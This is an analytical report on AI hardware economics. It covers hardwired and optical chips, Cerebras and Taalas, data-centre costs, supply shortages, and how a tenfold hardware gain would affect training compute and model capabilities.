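The chips also lose their value when customers stop using the model. Bajic claims that the HC1 costs a twentieth as much to build as its competitors. If it stays useful for one year and a GPU for five, and both produce the same output, its hardware cost per year would be a quarter of the GPU's rather than a twentieth.

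Small adapters can extend a chip's life by adjusting the model for new tasks, but they can't turn it into a much better model. Wright and colleagues think fixed hardware can keep up because developers release major new versions about once a year. But developers often release smaller updates in between, and a fixed chip can't take full advantage of them.

AMD (2026) announced in August that it had agreed to buy Taalas and would combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs. According to 凤凰网, GPUs would handle prefill and Taalas chips would handle decode. Customers could also test a model on GPUs and move it to fixed chips once they were satisfied. In late November, LeMagIT's *Puces IA : AMD consolide son offre avec les puces de Taalas* (2026) said it was still unclear how AMD would fit the technology into its product range.

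### Models made of glass

Wright and colleagues propose going further and building a model into the physical structure of a material, creating what they call a physical foundation model. Their example is a long glass fibre whose refractive index varies from point to point, with each tiny region acting as a parameter. Intense pulses of light carry the input through the fibre. How the glass bends a pulse depends on the pulse's intensity, which provides the nonlinear steps that weaker light can't, so a single pass could perform a whole network's computation.

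Everything in the table is a rough calculation, including the GPU figures.

| | 10¹² parameters | 10¹⁵ parameters | 10¹⁸ parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the glass | 1 mm × 1 mm × 1 m | 1 cm × 1 cm × 10 m | 10 cm × 10 cm × 100 m |
| Energy per pass, glass | 0.0001 J | 0.001 J | 0.01 J |
| Energy per pass, GPUs | 1 J | 1,000 J | 1,000,000 J |
| Time per pass, glass | 0.1 microseconds | 1 microsecond | 10 microseconds |
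| Time per pass, GPUs | 25 milliseconds | 25 milliseconds | 25 milliseconds |

The calculated energy advantage grows from 10,000-fold to 100-million-fold because the number of inputs and outputs grows only with the cube root of the number of parameters. For a trillion parameters, there are 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs. Converting them at 100 picojoules each would take 2 microjoules of the total 100, and making the pulse intense enough takes most of the other 98.

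The comparison favors the glass because it assumes that the GPUs use every weight for every token. Most models with a trillion parameters are mixtures of experts, which use only a small share of their weights for each token. If a model used a twentieth of its weights per token, the GPUs would need 0.05 joules and the advantage would shrink from 10,000-fold to 500-fold. Wright and colleagues also say that their estimates for the surrounding electronics are probably not accurate to within a factor of ten.

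The harder problem is making such a device do anything useful. Nobody knows how to transfer an existing model's weights into glass, so developers would probably have to train the design by simulating how light moves through it, which takes far more computation than simulating an ordinary network. Each copy would also differ slightly from the simulation, and a single defect could ruin a copy. Laser Focus World's *Photons power AI chip, calculations at speed of light* describes a prototype with its calculation fixed in the chip's nanostructure, but it is far smaller than a language model.

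Wright and colleagues also cite a proposal for the Hardwired-Neurons LPU, an electronic chip that would store weights in the routes of its metal wires. Its designers predict about 1,000 times the energy efficiency of GPUs. That is more than Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the gain possible from better digital arithmetic, so much of the improvement would probably have to come from avoiding memory reads. In that case, the chip's advantage would shrink when GPUs serve large batches, as the HC1's does.

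### How close each design is to a useful language model

| Rank | Design | Language models run so far | Evidence of a gain over GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Taalas HC1 | Llama 3.1 8B, open to outside developers | About ninefold or more in speed for one user; smaller energy gain in large batches |
| 2 | Lightmatter's processor | BERT and small text generators | None in energy per operation |
| 3 | Other optical processors | None among those compared here | Up to 500-fold in speed on one optimisation problem |
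| 4 | Hardwired-Neurons LPU and physical foundation models | None | Calculations only |

Taalas is well ahead, but Llama 3.1 8B came out in 2024 and is far less capable than current models. The HC2 will be a better test because it is meant to run a model that customers might still choose over the ones available on GPUs. Even if the HC2 succeeds, it will only make inference cheaper or faster, since training changes the weights at every step. Optical processors could in principle speed up training, but they would first need to become much larger and more precise without using more energy per operation.

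## How much of a chip's gain reaches the world's AI compute, and how soon?

A chip that is ten times better per dollar could make a whole data centre ten times as productive if it does more work with the same power and network, but only about 1.5 times as productive if it merely costs less. A new design takes years to reach volume production, and it adds little to the world's total compute until it has a large share of the market. If buyers spent 5 per cent of their money on chips ten times better than the rest, they would get 1.45 times as much compute in total.

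### What a data centre spends its money on

Amelia Michael and Epoch AI's Ben Cottier estimated in May 2026 that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. Spreading the building cost over the life of the equipment, at the industry's usual cost of capital, gives a total of $8.5 billion a year. They assumed the data centre uses racks of Nvidia's GB200.

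| Cost | Per year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, including accelerators and memory | $5.1 billion | 60% |
| Networks, buildings, electrical equipment and land | about $2.5 billion | 29% |
| Running costs | $0.9 billion | 11% |
| Electricity (part of running costs) | about $0.6 billion | 7% |

The electricity figure is based on Epoch AI's assumptions that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and that equipment draws 71 per cent of its maximum power on average.

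Accelerators are only part of the cost of a data center. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports a finer breakdown by the broker Bernstein, which put the cost of building one at $35 billion per gigawatt. GPUs accounted for 39 per cent of that, networking for 13 per cent, and mechanical and electrical systems, such as generators, transformers and cooling, for about a third. CPUs accounted for 3 per cent and storage for at most 1.5 per cent.

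Amdahl's law applies to cost as well as time. If a startup sold accelerators with the same speed and power as a GPU for a tenth of the price, the accelerators' part of a data centre's cost would fall from 39 to 3.9, while the other 61 would stay the same. The total would fall from 100 to about 65, so each dollar would buy 1.5 times as much compute. Free accelerators would raise that only to 1.6 times.

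The result is very different if the chip costs the same as the GPU and does ten times the work. The table uses Bernstein's shares and ignores running costs.

| New accelerator, compared with a GPU | Other equipment needed | Gain in work per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the price, same speed and power | Same as before | 1.5 times |
| Same price, ten times the speed and power | Ten times the network, cooling and electrical equipment | 1.9 times |
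| Same price and power, ten times the speed | Ten times the network | 4.6 times |
| Same price and power, ten times the speed | Same as before | 10 times |

All four chips are ten times better per dollar, but only the last makes the whole data centre ten times better. Energy per operation therefore matters far more than its effect on the electricity bill, because every extra watt also needs transformers and cooling.

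A chip that is only cheaper would save buyers 35 per cent of the building cost. Nvidia could match most of that saving by giving up its gross profit, which Bernstein estimates at about 29 per cent of the building cost.

Cheaper processors alone would achieve even less. Epoch AI estimates that HBM made up 63 per cent of the component costs of leading AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, packaging 15 per cent, and the logic dies, which do the arithmetic, 13 per cent. If the logic dies cost a tenth as much, the chip would be only about 12 per cent cheaper to make.

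A full tenfold gain could make existing machines obsolete. The new system would do the work of a one-gigawatt GPU site for about $0.85 billion a year, including its own hardware and building, while just running the old site costs $0.9 billion. The owner would have little reason to keep the old GPUs on, even though they were already paid for, unless new machines were hard to get.

### Which shortages new designs escape

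New AI hardware has been hard to get for several years. A GPU needs logic wafers from a leading-edge factory, HBM, and advanced packaging, which joins the logic chips and HBM on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90 per cent of the world's HBM and advanced packaging in 2025, by value, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic wafers. AI companies could get more wafers by outbidding the phone and PC makers that bought much of the rest, but they could get little more HBM this way because they already used nearly all of it.

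Packaging was the main limit on AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC then nearly doubled its packaging capacity, and HBM became the limit. New chips such as the B300 carried more memory each, and by the second half of 2025 the four designers were using almost all the HBM that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron could make. Some customers reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. Epoch expects the shortage to last through 2027, in line with the International Energy Agency's forecast. Epoch also expects logic wafers to become scarcer as AI chips move to 3-nanometre processes.

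The shortage has made GPU systems more expensive. Tom's Hardware reports a Morgan Stanley estimate of $7.8 million for a rack of Nvidia's new Rubin GPUs, compared with about $4 million for a GB300 rack. Memory accounts for about a quarter of the Rubin rack's cost. Zafar reports in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* that Bernstein expects the newest HBM to cost $53 per gigabyte in 2027.

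Designs that keep their weights in SRAM benefit to some extent. A Cerebras wafer needs no HBM, and the company does its own packaging. Its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, told analysts in November that long waits and higher prices for GPUs had created an opening for its hardware (Wheatley, 2026, *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*).

But higher memory prices have raised Cerebras's costs too. Each CS-3 comes with a server that stores key-value caches in 6 terabytes of ordinary DRAM, which has also become scarce. Xie and colleagues raised their estimate of the parts cost from $350,000 to $450,000 because of memory prices alone.

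SRAM also remains much more expensive than HBM. A wafer costs Cerebras about $20,000 and holds 44 gigabytes, or $455 per gigabyte. Even if we count only the half of the wafer that SRAM occupies, the cost is about $230 per gigabyte, more than four times Bernstein's forecast for HBM. Matching the 20 terabytes of HBM in one GB300 rack would take about 455 wafers, and the bare silicon alone would cost $9 million. The shortage helps SRAM machines sell to customers who want speed, but the shortage would have to get several times worse before SRAM became a cheap way to store large models.

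Wafer supply does not yet limit Cerebras. Machines totalling 750 megawatts, at 25 kilowatts each, would take about 30,000 wafers, less than 1 per cent of what the world's 3- to 5-nanometre factories make in a year. The company's custom parts could be harder to scale. The power modules come from one supplier, Vicor, and cost almost as much per machine as the wafer.

Shortages affect other unusual designs differently. Taalas avoids the shortages of HBM and packaging, while optical links depend on scarce lasers. Samsung's computing memory is itself a form of HBM, which has no spare production capacity, so every unit made displaces other HBM.

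Chips of any design need electricity. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* concludes that the time it takes to get power affects a data centre's returns more than energy prices or tax incentives do. It estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its life. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt site takes about two years to build.

More efficient chips can do more work with the same power supply, but Amdahl's law limits this gain too. GPUs use about 40 per cent of the power in an AI data centre. If accelerators used a tenth of the energy per operation and everything else used as much per operation as before, a site could do about 1.6 times the work. A tenfold gain would also require cutting the energy that networks, CPUs, memory and cooling use per operation.

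### From design to volume production

A new accelerator usually takes two to three years from the start of design to volume production. Google was unusually quick with its first TPU, which was in its data centres 15 months after the project started. Taalas, founded in 2023, showed its first product in early 2026. Even after a design is finished, the factory has to start making the logic dies for each order about 16 weeks before the chips ship.

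Winning customers can take much longer. Cerebras unveiled its first wafer in 2019. According to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Partners With Cerebras For 750 MW Computing Power Deal Through 2028*, engineers from Cerebras and OpenAI had met regularly since 2017, but OpenAI didn't place its large order until the end of 2025.

Nvidia's own designs spread much faster. The GB300 accounted for more than half of all spending on AI chips within a year of its announcement in March 2025. Buyers could run their existing software on it, and Nvidia had already reserved the memory and packaging.

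Each year of delay also cuts a challenger's lead by about a third, because GPUs keep improving.

Two earlier challengers show that a modest advantage does little to win sales. Graphcore, a British startup, sold processors that kept 900 megabytes of SRAM on each chip and had no HBM. Investors valued it at $2.8 billion in 2020, but its revenue in 2022 was only $2.7 million. SoftBank bought it in 2024, reportedly for less than investors had put in. Language models had become too large for the processors' on-chip memory, and most developers had written their software for Nvidia's GPUs.

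Intel had more money and an established sales force. It bought the startup Habana Labs for about $2 billion in 2019 and developed its Gaudi accelerators. In 2024, Intel projected that Gaudi 3 would be about 50 per cent faster than the H100 and set its price at roughly two-thirds that of comparable hardware, which implies more than twice the performance per dollar. That October its chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, said that Gaudi would miss its sales target of $500 million for the year. He blamed the transition between chip generations and software that was hard to use. Nvidia was then selling more than $30 billion of data-centre products a quarter.

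So a twofold advantage in specifications was not enough to overcome unfamiliar software. Neither company offered a tenfold gain on the models that buyers most wanted to run, so their failures are weaker evidence of what would happen if a company did. The savings from a gain that large would cover the cost of a great deal of reprogramming.

Software is also less of a barrier for some buyers than it was for Graphcore's customers. Google and Amazon succeeded with their own accelerators partly because they were their own first customers and could adapt their software to the hardware. A company that serves one model to millions of users only has to port that model, and its users may never notice the switch. Training is harder to move to a new chip because researchers constantly change their code.

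A startup's chip technology can also reach the market through a larger company. Nvidia turned Groq's technology into a rack-scale product within months of licensing it, and AMD is buying Taalas. Even so, Patel and Singh cite estimates that GPUs still bring in about 80 per cent of accelerator revenue and that Nvidia will keep 70 to 75 per cent of the market through the decade.

### How market share turns into compute

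If a share s of spending goes to systems that are ten times better per dollar, and the rest buys ordinary ones, total compute bought changes by a factor of

(1 − s) + 10s = 1 + 9s

If chips with a tenfold gain have a 5 per cent share, the world's total AI compute is 1.45 times what it would otherwise be. Doubling the total takes an 11 per cent share. If the gain is that the chips are ten times cheaper, but the rest of the data centre costs as much as before, a 5 per cent share adds less than 3 per cent to the total.

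Even the larger gain is less dramatic when compared with the market's growth. According to Epoch, the total computing power of AI chips sold per quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, so a 1.45-fold increase equals about five months of ordinary growth. A tenfold increase, which would require the new design to take the whole market, equals two and a half years.

The same growth means that old chips soon make up a small share of all chips sold. If sales grow by a factor of g each year, the last year's chips make up 1 − 1/g of all those ever sold. If g is 2.5, that share is 60 per cent, and the last two years' chips make up 84 per cent. A design that took all sales and kept its tenfold lead would raise the world's total stock of AI compute to 6.4 times its trend level within a year.

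A newcomer would start much smaller. The table shows a case in which its share of spending rises from 1 to 20 per cent in two years and its chips stay ten times better than its competitors' throughout.

| Year | Share of spending | Compute sold that year, relative to trend | Total stock, relative to trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.09 times | 1.05 times |
| 2 | 5% | 1.45 times | 1.3 times |
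| 3 | 20% | 2.8 times | 2.2 times |

If performance per dollar keeps rising by 49 per cent a year, total spending has to grow about 1.7-fold a year to produce the 2.5-fold trend. The newcomer's sales would therefore have to grow 56-fold between the first year and the third, which is very fast for a hardware company. Such a pace is conceivable for a company that starts small, since Cerebras (2026) said in August that it would expand its manufacturing capacity more than tenfold during 2026. But each further expansion needs far more factories, parts and power.

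Cerebras is still well below the first row. Its adjusted revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $231 million, up 70 per cent from a year earlier. Even though that figure includes its cloud services, it is less than half a per cent of what buyers spent on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025. Cerebras has signed Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft as customers, but Wheatley notes that its backlog of orders grew only from $25 billion to $26 billion in the quarter, which suggests those deals are small so far.

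### OpenAI's order for Cerebras machines

Most of that backlog comes from OpenAI, which announced in January that it would add 750 megawatts of Cerebras capacity in stages through 2028 (OpenAI, 2026). Each stage runs for three to four years, and OpenAI has an option on another 1.25 gigawatts, according to Xie and colleagues.

Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips sold by the largest makers up to the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, including cooling and other equipment. The order equals 2.5 per cent of that. The total is growing quickly, and if it triples by the end of 2028, the order's share will be about 0.8 per cent, or 2.2 per cent if OpenAI takes up the whole option.

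The 30,000 wafers would match the arithmetic throughput of roughly 470,000 H100s, about a third of the capacity of the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. This comparison understates the value of the order, because OpenAI wants the wafers for fast decode.

Cerebras also needs data-centre space for its chips. By August it had more than 600 megawatts of capacity running or under contract for delivery by the end of 2027, according to The Energy Mag's *Cerebras Systems Details Q2 2026 Results*. That is less than OpenAI's order alone, with a year left to secure the rest.

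OpenAI is paying Cerebras about as much per watt as it would pay for GPUs, or somewhat more, which makes sense if it can charge its own customers extra for speed. Cerebras reported $24.6 billion of orders at the end of 2025, essentially all from OpenAI. Over three to four years, that comes to between $8 billion and $11 billion per gigawatt per year, compared with Epoch's estimate of $8.5 billion for owning and running a GPU data centre. OpenAI also reimburses rent and electricity, so the price is higher if the $24.6 billion excludes them. In return, Cerebras granted OpenAI the right to buy shares for almost nothing, which Xie and colleagues value at up to about 10 per cent of the expected revenue.

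## What would a tenfold gain do to the growth of training compute?

If every dollar spent on training suddenly bought ten times as much computation, developers would reach each new size of training run only about 1.4 years sooner, because training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, already grows fivefold a year. Most of that growth comes from rising spending. A hardware gain would therefore matter most if spending stopped growing, but even then it would make up for less than two years of the lost growth.

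### What determines the size of a training run

A run's training compute is the product of five quantities:

training compute = value of the developer's hardware × share given to the run × FLOP/s per dollar × utilisation × training time

Suppose a developer owns $10 billion of H100s, at the price of $26,000 each that Epoch AI uses for 2025, and gives half of them to one training run for 100 days. At 30 per cent utilisation, meaning that the run uses 30 per cent of the chips' peak speed, those 192,000 chips perform about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Training Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run, took about the same number.

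The run uses up only part of the hardware's life, so its cost is

cost of the run = value of the hardware × share given to the run × training time/lifetime

Putting the two formulas together gives

training compute = cost of the run × FLOP/s per dollar × lifetime × utilisation

If the H100s last five years, the run costs about $270 million, not counting servers, buildings and electricity. Training for twice as long doubles both the compute and the cost. To get more compute for the same money, a developer needs better price-performance, higher utilisation or hardware that lasts longer. Even raising utilisation from 30 to 100 per cent would give only a 3.3-fold gain.

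### Spending has driven most of the growth

Epoch AI gave these trends in November 2026:

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models, since 2020 | 5 times |
| Cost of training them | 3.5 times |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times |

Training compute grows 5 times a year and spending grows 3.5 times, which leaves growth of about 1.4 times a year from everything else. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for 78 per cent of the growth. The rest is close to the combined effect of better chips and higher utilisation. Epoch AI's longer-run estimate of price-performance growth is 1.35 times a year, a little slower than the 49 per cent a year since 2023. It also found that utilisation rose about 1.1 times a year, though this is based on only 22 models.

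The fivefold trend has a 90 per cent interval of four to six. Its recent part is less certain because, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes, data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI's total computing power grew about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025, which makes a sharp break in the trend before 2026 unlikely.

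Training compute can't outgrow chip sales forever. It has outgrown them so far partly because developers train for longer, and partly because the leading developers have taken a larger share of the world's chips. Training time has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, but beyond some length, extending a run is a mistake.

A developer who wants the best possible model by a given date can start early on today's hardware or wait for better chips and algorithms. If together these improve at a continuous rate g, the effective compute of a run of length t ending on that date is proportional to t × e^(−gt), which is highest when t = 1/g. Epoch assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, so g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.4, and the best length is 8.6 months. On current trends, frontier runs will reach that length around May 2027, with a 90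 per cent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If nothing else changed, growth in training compute would then fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year.

Faster hardware progress lowers this limit on the length of training runs, because developers gain more by waiting for better chips. If hardware improved by an extra factor of ten over five years, the best length would fall to about 6.5 months, and the developer would lose a quarter of the gain. A sudden tenfold gain on a known date would have a stronger effect. The new chips could do a nine-month run in 27 days, so a developer who expected them within eight months would finish sooner by waiting.

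The share of hardware given to one run has more room to grow. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments and a much smaller part to final training runs. A developer could shift machines from experiments to one large run, but it would then test fewer ideas for improving the next model.

### Four versions of a tenfold gain

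The effect of a tenfold gain depends on whether it comes on top of ordinary progress and on what happens to spending. The table assumes that the gain applies to the whole training system and that spending on training follows its trend, except where noted.

| Case | Growth in training compute per year | Total increase over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Existing trend | 5 times | 3,100 times |
| 1. Sudden tenfold gain, then the existing trend | 5 times, after one jump | 31,000 times |
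| 2. Tenfold over five years, including ordinary progress | 5.3 times | 4,300 times |
| 3. Tenfold over five years, on top of ordinary progress | 7.9 times | 31,000 times |
| Spending stops growing, ordinary hardware progress | 1.4 times | 6 times |
| 4. Spending stops growing, tenfold on top of ordinary progress | 2.3 times | 60 times |

In case 1, a tenfold gain saves ln 10/ln 5, or 1.4 years. The same gain equals 2.5 years of growth in chip sales, which grow more slowly than training compute.

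A company that promises chips ten times better than today's in five years is offering case 2. At the trend rate of 49 per cent a year, chips would improve 7.3-fold in that time, so the promised chip would be only 1.36 times as good as an ordinary one. At 66 per cent a year, the upper end of Epoch's interval for the trend, ordinary chips would improve 12.6-fold and the promised chip would be worse than them.

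Case 3 would break with the past. Training compute would grow 7.9 times a year instead of 5, because a tenfold gain spread over five years multiplies each year's growth by 1.58. But hardware would have to become 73 times better per dollar in those five years, and the extra growth would end when the gain was complete.

In case 4, the hardware gain raises the growth of training compute from 1.4 to 2.3 times a year, still less than half the current rate. Spending on training would have grown 525-fold over the five years if it had stayed on trend, and the tenfold hardware gain makes up for only the first 1.8 years of that growth.

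No design on offer provides a tenfold gain for training. The best-supported improvement is the 1.3- to 1.6-fold speedup that Tithi and colleagues calculated for optical links. At the current trend, training compute grows by that much in two to three and a half months. Wafer-scale chips do less arithmetic per dollar than GPUs, and chips with a built-in model can't train at all.

### Which limit the gain has to loosen

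A gain in hardware raises training compute only if it eases the constraint that limits developers. Developers who are short of money need more work per dollar, and those who are short of electricity need more work per joule, counting networks and cooling as well as chips. A shortage of chips usually comes from a shortage of one component. If memory makers can supply HBM for only ten million accelerators, cutting the price of an accelerator to a tenth wouldn't allow more to be built. The chip maker would also have little reason to cut the price, since it could sell every chip at the old one. Developers would instead need chips that do more work per gigabyte of HBM, or that use none.

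At a site with a fixed supply of one gigawatt, the effect of a tenfold gain depends heavily on the type of gain. Epoch estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s in 1.9 gigawatts of data centres at the end of 2025, or about 900,000 per gigawatt. At 30 per cent utilisation, a one-gigawatt site with that many H100 equivalents could perform 2.3 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, more than four times the total used to train Grok 4.

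| Change in hardware | Work the site can do | Largest 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2.3 × 10²⁷ |
| Accelerators cost a tenth as much | 1 | 2.3 × 10²⁷ |
| Optical links speed up training by 1.3 to 1.6 times | 1.3–1.6 times | 3.0–3.7 × 10²⁷ |
| Accelerators use a tenth of the energy per operation | 1.6 times | 3.6 × 10²⁷ |
| All equipment uses a tenth of the energy per operation | 10 times | 2.3 × 10²⁸ |

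Cheaper accelerators don't make the run larger, because the site has no power for more of them. They would save the owner about $13 billion of the $38 billion it costs to build such a site. That would pay for roughly half of a second site with the same cheap chips, but the owner would need another power connection and about two years to build. Using the energy savings in the last two rows also costs money, because the owner has to buy enough equipment to use the freed power.

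At the end of 2026, money seems to be the least restrictive of the three limits for the leading developers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how Anthropic's suppliers and partners borrowed nearly $50 billion for a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Investors lent $34.5 billion of this for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. Broadcom, which helps make the TPUs, promised to cover part of any losses on $30 billion of that debt. The other $4.5 billion was lent without that promise at 8.5 per cent interest, compared with 5.75 per cent for most of the protected debt.

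However, the capital spending of five large cloud companies was on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. They would then have to borrow or draw on savings to keep expanding.

The evidence for a shortage of chips is stronger. By May 2026, GPU rental prices had risen about 30 per cent since the start of the year. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion that year to expand its capacity, and that its customers were still asking for more. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them at a fixed model size is growing 3.4-fold. The demand figure is rough because it is based on totals from Google and others that don't show model size.

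A new accelerator that is mainly cheaper would therefore ease the limit that currently matters least. One that doesn't use HBM would help more, provided it was also good at training. Electricity could become the tightest limit once memory makers have added capacity, and it already is for any developer whose chips arrive before its power connection is ready.

### Would cheaper compute raise total spending?

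The four cases treat spending as independent of price, but buyers respond to prices. Economists measure this response as an elasticity, e. The amount of compute bought changes in proportion to price^(−e), and total spending in proportion to price^(1−e). Suppose the price falls to a tenth. If e is 1, buyers get ten times as much compute for the same total spending. If e is 0.5, they buy 3.2 times as much compute and spend about a third as much as before. If e is 1.5, they buy 32 times as much compute and spend 3.2 times as much as before, which would lengthen the jump in training compute from 1.4 years to 2.1.

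The best direct estimate of how demand responds to price comes from the market for using models. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where many providers sell access to the same models. Using day-to-day price differences between providers of the same model, they found price elasticities of demand just above 1. They conclude that there is little short-run scope for the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency raises total use of a resource.

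Their estimate probably overstates how much total use would rise if every provider cut prices, because when only one does, some of its new customers are switching from other providers. But a few days is too short for anyone to design a product around cheaper tokens, so the long-run response could be much larger.

Over longer periods, spending has risen while prices fell. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about five- to tenfold a year. Yet Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid per token stayed roughly constant, because customers moved to better models as they appeared. Customers also use more tokens per request. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that the average prompt grew from 1,500 tokens to more than 6,000, mainly because of programming.

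Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls this pattern a classic Jevons paradox and puts the capital spending of the large cloud companies at nearly $700 billion for 2026. But the models also improved greatly over the same years. People may be spending more because AI can do more, and might have done so even if the price of compute hadn't changed, so the trend doesn't show what a price cut alone would do.

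Developers' demand for training compute is harder still to estimate, because it depends on competition and on how much they expect a better model to earn. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes a cycle in which investment produced more capable systems, which attracted users and then further investment. A hardware gain would strengthen that cycle if the resulting models earned more. So far, revenue has grown fast enough to sustain the cycle. OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled to more than $40 billion in the year to August 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026).

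A sudden gain could also reduce spending for a while. The TPU racks in the Anthropic deal are the lenders' collateral if Anthropic stops paying, and a machine ten times better at the same price would make those racks nearly worthless. Lenders who had suffered or feared such a loss would demand higher interest or more guarantees on the next loan. A gradual gain, or one that companies announced well in advance, would do less damage because lenders could allow for it.

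More efficient inference can increase training compute by freeing hardware for training. Suppose a developer uses half its machines to serve customers, and serving them becomes ten times more efficient. If customers used no more than before, 95 per cent of the machines would be free for research, up from 50 per cent, and training compute could rise 1.9-fold. If customers used ten times as much, serving them would still take half the machines, but the developer would probably have more revenue to buy new ones.

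The evidence suggests that a tenfold price cut would leave total spending about the same at first and raise it over several years. The four cases are therefore reasonable for the short run and perhaps too low for the long run, as long as chips and electricity are available.

### Will compute growth slow before 2030?

The most common argument for a slowdown is that spending can't keep multiplying. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of current frontier training runs at about $500 million. If that cost grew 3.5-fold a year for four years, a run in 2030 would cost $75 billion. The report warns that companies may cut back sharply if such investments fail to bring in revenue. A tenfold hardware gain would reduce the cost of the same run to $7.5 billion, which several companies could already afford.

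Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* adds that larger projects take longer, so investors wait longer to see whether the last one paid off. A company can buy $1 billion of GPUs in about half a year. A data centre costing $10 billion to $30 billion takes two to three years, and an investment of $300 billion would require new chip factories, which take four to five years. Epoch estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time, and calculates that this would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035.

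Better hardware would shorten these waits by keeping projects small. If $30 billion of new machines could do the work of $300 billion of old ones, a developer wouldn't have to wait for new factories, unless the new machines needed factories that didn't exist yet. Smaller projects would also avoid some of the extra costs of building quickly. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that these costs rise faster than investment because rapid growth strains supply chains.

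The slowdown hasn't yet appeared in the leading developers' spending. In its article on lead times, Epoch assumed that OpenAI's stock of compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year. But OpenAI expected to triple its spending on compute in 2026, to $50 billion. In November, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* still put growth in compute spending at threefold a year for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic. Long lead times could slow growth later, since much of the capacity opening in 2026 comes from decisions made a year or two earlier.

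These companies have grown faster than the world's supply of chips by taking a larger share of it. Epoch estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If their compute keeps quadrupling each year while the world's triples, a 20 per cent share becomes 40 per cent in about two and a half years and 80 per cent within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as total supply.

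For training compute to keep growing fourfold a year from that point, the whole industry's spending would have to rise about 2.7-fold a year, assuming chips continue to improve by 49 per cent a year. Epoch expects AI capital spending to be around $1 trillion in 2027. Five years of such growth would take annual spending to about $140 trillion, more than the world now produces in a year. An extra tenfold gain in hardware over the same five years would lower the required growth to 1.7-fold a year, the rate at which the large cloud companies are now increasing their spending. Annual spending would still reach about $14 trillion, more than a tenth of today's world output. The hardware gain would make the growth easier to finance for two or three years, but the growth couldn't be sustained unless AI also made the economy much larger.

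Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* is more optimistic than these calculations might suggest. It argues that existing trends in compute, investment, data and energy can feasibly continue until 2030. It names a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons for a slowdown. A hardware gain could help with the shortages, but it would help with investor confidence only if the savings made AI more profitable.

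Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examines four constraints, and two of them, the supply of training data and the "latency wall", would remain however cheap arithmetic became. The latency wall exists because each training step can't start until the one before it finishes, and every step includes delays that more chips can't remove. Ten times as much arithmetic per dollar wouldn't shorten those delays, though faster links or larger chips might.

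Growth in training spending seems more likely to slow than to stop completely. If it fell from 3.5 to 1.7 times a year, training compute would grow 2.4-fold a year with ordinary hardware progress and 3.9-fold with an extra tenfold gain spread over five years. The extra gain would recover more than half of the lost growth. But it would have to arrive in time, and new accelerators take so long to reach the market in large numbers that a design started now is unlikely to have much effect on training compute before 2030.

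## What would ten times more training compute do for AI capabilities?

Ten times more training compute would probably improve the best AI models by about as much as eight months of recent progress, though the evidence is consistent with anything from four months to a year. That is less than the 1.4 years developers now take to increase training compute tenfold, because algorithms and training data also improve during that time, and a sudden hardware gain wouldn't bring all of those improvements forward.

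### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p. In 2020, OpenAI researchers found that the average loss falls as a power of training compute C:

loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which is a fall of 11 per cent.

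Later studies separated out the part of the loss that no model can remove because text is never fully predictable. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts this floor at 1.9 for its data and finds that the rest of the loss falls as compute grows, with an exponent of 0.093. For a model with a loss of 2.9, which is 1.0 above the floor, ten times the compute would reduce that 1.0 to 0.81 and the total to 2.71. The probability that the model typically assigns to the correct token would rise from 5.5 to 6.7 per cent.

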